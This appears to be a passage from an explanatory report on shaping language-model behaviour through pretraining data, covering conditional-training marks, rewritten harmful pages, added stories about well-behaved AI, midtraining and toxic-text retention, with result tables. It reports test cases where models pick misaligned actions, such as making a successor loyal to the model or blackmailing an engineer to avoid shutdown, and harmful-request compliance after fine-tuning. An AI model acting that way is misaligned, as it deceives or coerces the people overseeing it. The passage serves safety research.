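The developer then puts the good mark at the start of every prompt. Korbak and colleagues reported up to ten times less undesirable content, including with prompts chosen to provoke it, and no loss of performance on other tasks. Conditional training also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. But these were very small models, with around 100 million weights.

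A mark of this kind is more dependable than an ordinary instruction because the developer knows what it meant in training. Recall the careers service whose examples fitted a rival type of document, one that avoids "he" and "she" for most jobs but calls nurses "she". Without any prompt, 31% of the descriptions of nurses avoided both words. Suppose the developer had marked every job description in the training data as neutral or gendered, and that the marks were right 98% of the time (an invented figure). Among descriptions of nurses marked neutral, the share that really avoid both words would be

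0.31 · 0.98 / (0.31 · 0.98 + 0.69 · 0.02) ≈ 0.96

A model that had learned these probabilities well would write a neutral description 96% of the time when given the neutral mark. More examples could never get the service past about 41%, but the mark can, because the rival's pages about nurses carry the gendered mark. The developer can also estimate the 98% figure in advance by having people check a sample of the marks.

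The mark reflects only what the labeller measured, though, so it repeats any mistakes a classifier makes about a dialect. The effect of marks also varies between tests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of toxicity mark on models with a billion weights. One kind, a sentence saying whether each text was toxic, lowered the models' toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on *RealToxicityPrompts*.

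Labelling every document takes extra computation, but *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak's thesis, describes the amount as small compared with pretraining. It also mentions later work that reduced toxicity by marking only a fraction of the data. Of his five methods, training the model to give bad text a low probability made it more resistant to attempts to provoke toxicity than conditional training did, and plain filtering gave better results than conditional training on a programming test.

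### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined removal, labelling and new text in the training data for a model with 1.7 billion weights. They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model then rewrote harmful pages to explain their subjects in context, which produced about 100 billion tokens. For example, one page that offered a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. For pages that scored 4 or 5, they also produced dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and turned these into essays about why such requests are wrong.

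Maini and colleagues trained models on successively richer data mixtures to see which steps mattered. After post-training, they fine-tuned each model on harmless math problems, which can weaken earlier safety training, and then counted how often it complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
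| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral essays | 20.0% |

Training only on the safest pages made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Maini and colleagues suggest that it hadn't learned how to respond to such requests because it had never seen any. A further step reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded to 8.4%. During pretraining, they scattered a warning tag through the harmful text. They then used a decoding method that compares several possible continuations, discards the half most likely to lead to the tag, and chooses among the rest by ordinary probability. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, about 30% of the requests still succeeded.

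Immediately after pretraining, harmful prompts succeeded 44% of the time with the standard base model and 11% of the time with the safety-pretrained one. Ordinary safety fine-tuning then brought the rate close to zero for every model, even the one trained on unfiltered text, but the mathematics training reopened the gap. Changing the pretraining data therefore matters most to companies that release base models or let customers fine-tune their models.

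The paper's introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests, but its test on 300 such requests found no increase. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with many of the same authors, compared starting these changes after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training. With ordinary decoding, starting at 20% to 60% often gave the most robust models, while steering at run time worked better when the changes began at the start.

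### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text contains many descriptions of AI systems, including novels in which they deceive people or refuse to be switched off. If a prompt tells a base model that it is an AI assistant, these descriptions are evidence about what an assistant does next. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each. The models then answered questions that offered two actions, one of them *misaligned*, such as making a successor system loyal to the model instead of to its developers.

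The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents, lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, which made up about 1% of the training text, lowered it to 9%. Adding documents in which AI systems behave badly raised it to 51%.

Tice and colleagues had written thousands of documents for each of these questions, so the model had in effect been trained on the test situations. They therefore wrote no documents for a second set of questions. On that set, the added text lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, which is good evidence that the model had learned more than particular answers.

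Part of the effect survived post-training. Both models received the same fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the added text then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with the added text scored four points lower on average across seven ability tests. The post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people rather than misconduct by the model, so it was a weaker test of whether the effect lasts than a large company's post-training would be.

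Anthropic has tried a similar method on its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models further on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a fictional test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour.

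The team thinks that a model without relevant safety training treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as the AI in a story would. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Adding documents worked, but so did fine-tuning on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas. In related tests, just 3 million tokens of these conversations brought misaligned behaviour almost to zero. All these results come from a developer testing its own models.

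Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) are less optimistic in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model is trained on further documents. In their main experiment, they trained a model with about 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about an invented world where dispatchers assign trading ships by a fair set of rules called the Charter. They then trained it to do the job on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. When the team repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the Charter, the rate fell to 13%.

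This change would be hard to notice in conversation, because both versions of the model described and endorsed the Charter about equally often. In tests without step-by-step reasoning, the added text raised the rate of Charter-following choices by 34 percentage points when a model learned the job through fine-tuning, but by only 8 when it learned through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study in which the effects of such midtraining tended to disappear during training for reasoning.

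These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's later training reinforced what the documents taught. They suggest that added text helps most when post-training reinforces it. That makes it a poor safeguard against mistakes in post-training, which is one of the main uses developers want for it. But the ship experiments mostly used one training run per setting, and the task was artificial.

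### Whether to keep toxic text

Developers who filter out toxic text assume that a model can't easily produce kinds of text it wasn't trained on. This holds fairly well for specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and were hard to teach it through later training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew.

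The assumption is weaker for toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* discusses why filtering provides lasting protection against dangerous knowledge but not against toxic text or compliance with harmful requests. It found that a few examples in the prompt could still make models based on those of Maini and colleagues behave badly. One likely reason is that a model has to read dangerous facts somewhere, but can produce an insult by arranging ordinary words in a pattern that the prompt supplies.

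Li and colleagues argue that some toxic text should stay because it makes toxicity easier to suppress later. A network has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for feature i, scaled to length one, they measure its *entanglement* as

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

An entanglement of 0 means that a developer can steer a feature without moving any other, and 1 means that the feature shares its direction with another. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, a feature that was rare in the training data had high entanglement, and adding more examples of it lowered the entanglement. If toxicity is rare in the pretraining data, steering away from it may also disturb unrelated features.

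To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained models with a billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of C4, adding increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25%. They trained each model twice. Simple classifiers detected toxicity in the activations slightly more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text than in the one with none. The table compares models trained with 0% and 10% 4chan text on two tests, with toxicity scored from 0 to 100. DPO trains a model on preferences.

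| Control applied | ToxiGen: 0% | ToxiGen: 10% | *RealToxicityPrompts*: 0% | *RealToxicityPrompts*: 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak activation steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong activation steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

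The model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained without it when no control was applied, but less toxic under every control in the table. Even the plain instruction worked better on it, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to toxic text to follow an instruction against it. The benefit of activation steering peaked at about 10% 4chan data and then shrank.

The 4chan model's advantage under strong steering comes partly from greater damage to the model. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose to about 25, compared with 18 for the clean model under the same steering and about 14 for either model without steering. Medium steering damaged the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damaged the clean one, so comparing those two settings is fairer. The 4chan model then scored 8.2 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 19.8, but 14.3 on *RealToxicityPrompts* against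 13.3. The results with weak steering support keeping toxic text more strongly, because weak steering lowered toxicity on both tests and hardly raised perplexity.

The experiment has two other weaknesses. The models trained on 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, so a control should have added the same amount of clean text. And C4 is unusually clean, so the 0% model's training data may have contained less toxic text than a commercial model's does after filtering. Ten per cent of this small collection is about 2 billion tokens, which would be 0.02% of a collection of 10 trillion. If the amount of toxic text matters more than its share, the text that a commercial filter misses may already be enough to produce the same effect.

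Other results give Li and colleagues some support. Longpre and colleagues found that training on more toxic text improved a model's recognition of toxicity, and Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe text made a model easier to misuse. Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on extra stories about bad AI was less misaligned after post-training than the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues, however, conclude that a model should learn about harmful subjects from rewritten pages. Much of the disagreement is about whether the model needs the original text or only an explanation of it.

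An experiment could settle this by training larger models on equal amounts of text in which the disputed portion is clean, toxic, toxic with a label, or rewritten. After giving each model the same modern post-training, researchers would measure its toxicity, recognition of toxicity and general ability. They would repeat the tests after fine-tuning the model or removing the run-time controls. Testing without the controls matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads one can switch off the steering, and a model trained on 4chan would then be more toxic than one trained on clean text.

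### Cost, definitions and access

A developer can test a new prompt in minutes, but testing a change to the pretraining data requires a new training run. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, for a model far smaller than current commercial ones, so most of these experiments used small models and few repetitions. Adding documents late in training takes much less computing. When the same team added its documents only in the last 1% of base training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout.

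Deciding what to change is harder. A participant at the 2020 workshop objected that a pretraining filter affects every later use of a general-purpose model. A historian may need the model to know the racist language of old newspapers, and a moderator needs it to recognise slurs. Toxicity filtering can also miss stereotypes. A thousand accurate profiles of female nurses contain nothing toxic, but together they can teach a model to refer to nurses as "she". The developer could add profiles of male nurses, but would first have to decide whether the model should reflect the present workforce, assume an equal split or make no assumption about gender. The experiments above mainly measured toxicity, compliance with harmful requests and the conduct of AI systems, so they offer little evidence about stereotypes like this one.

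Customers of a commercial model can't make any of these changes, and published summaries of training data are too coarse to show how a company filtered or labelled particular text. A careers service with an open base model could train it further on neutral job descriptions. But the midtraining experiments used tens or hundreds of millions of tokens, and the service would then have to train the model to act as an assistant without undoing the effect of the job descriptions.
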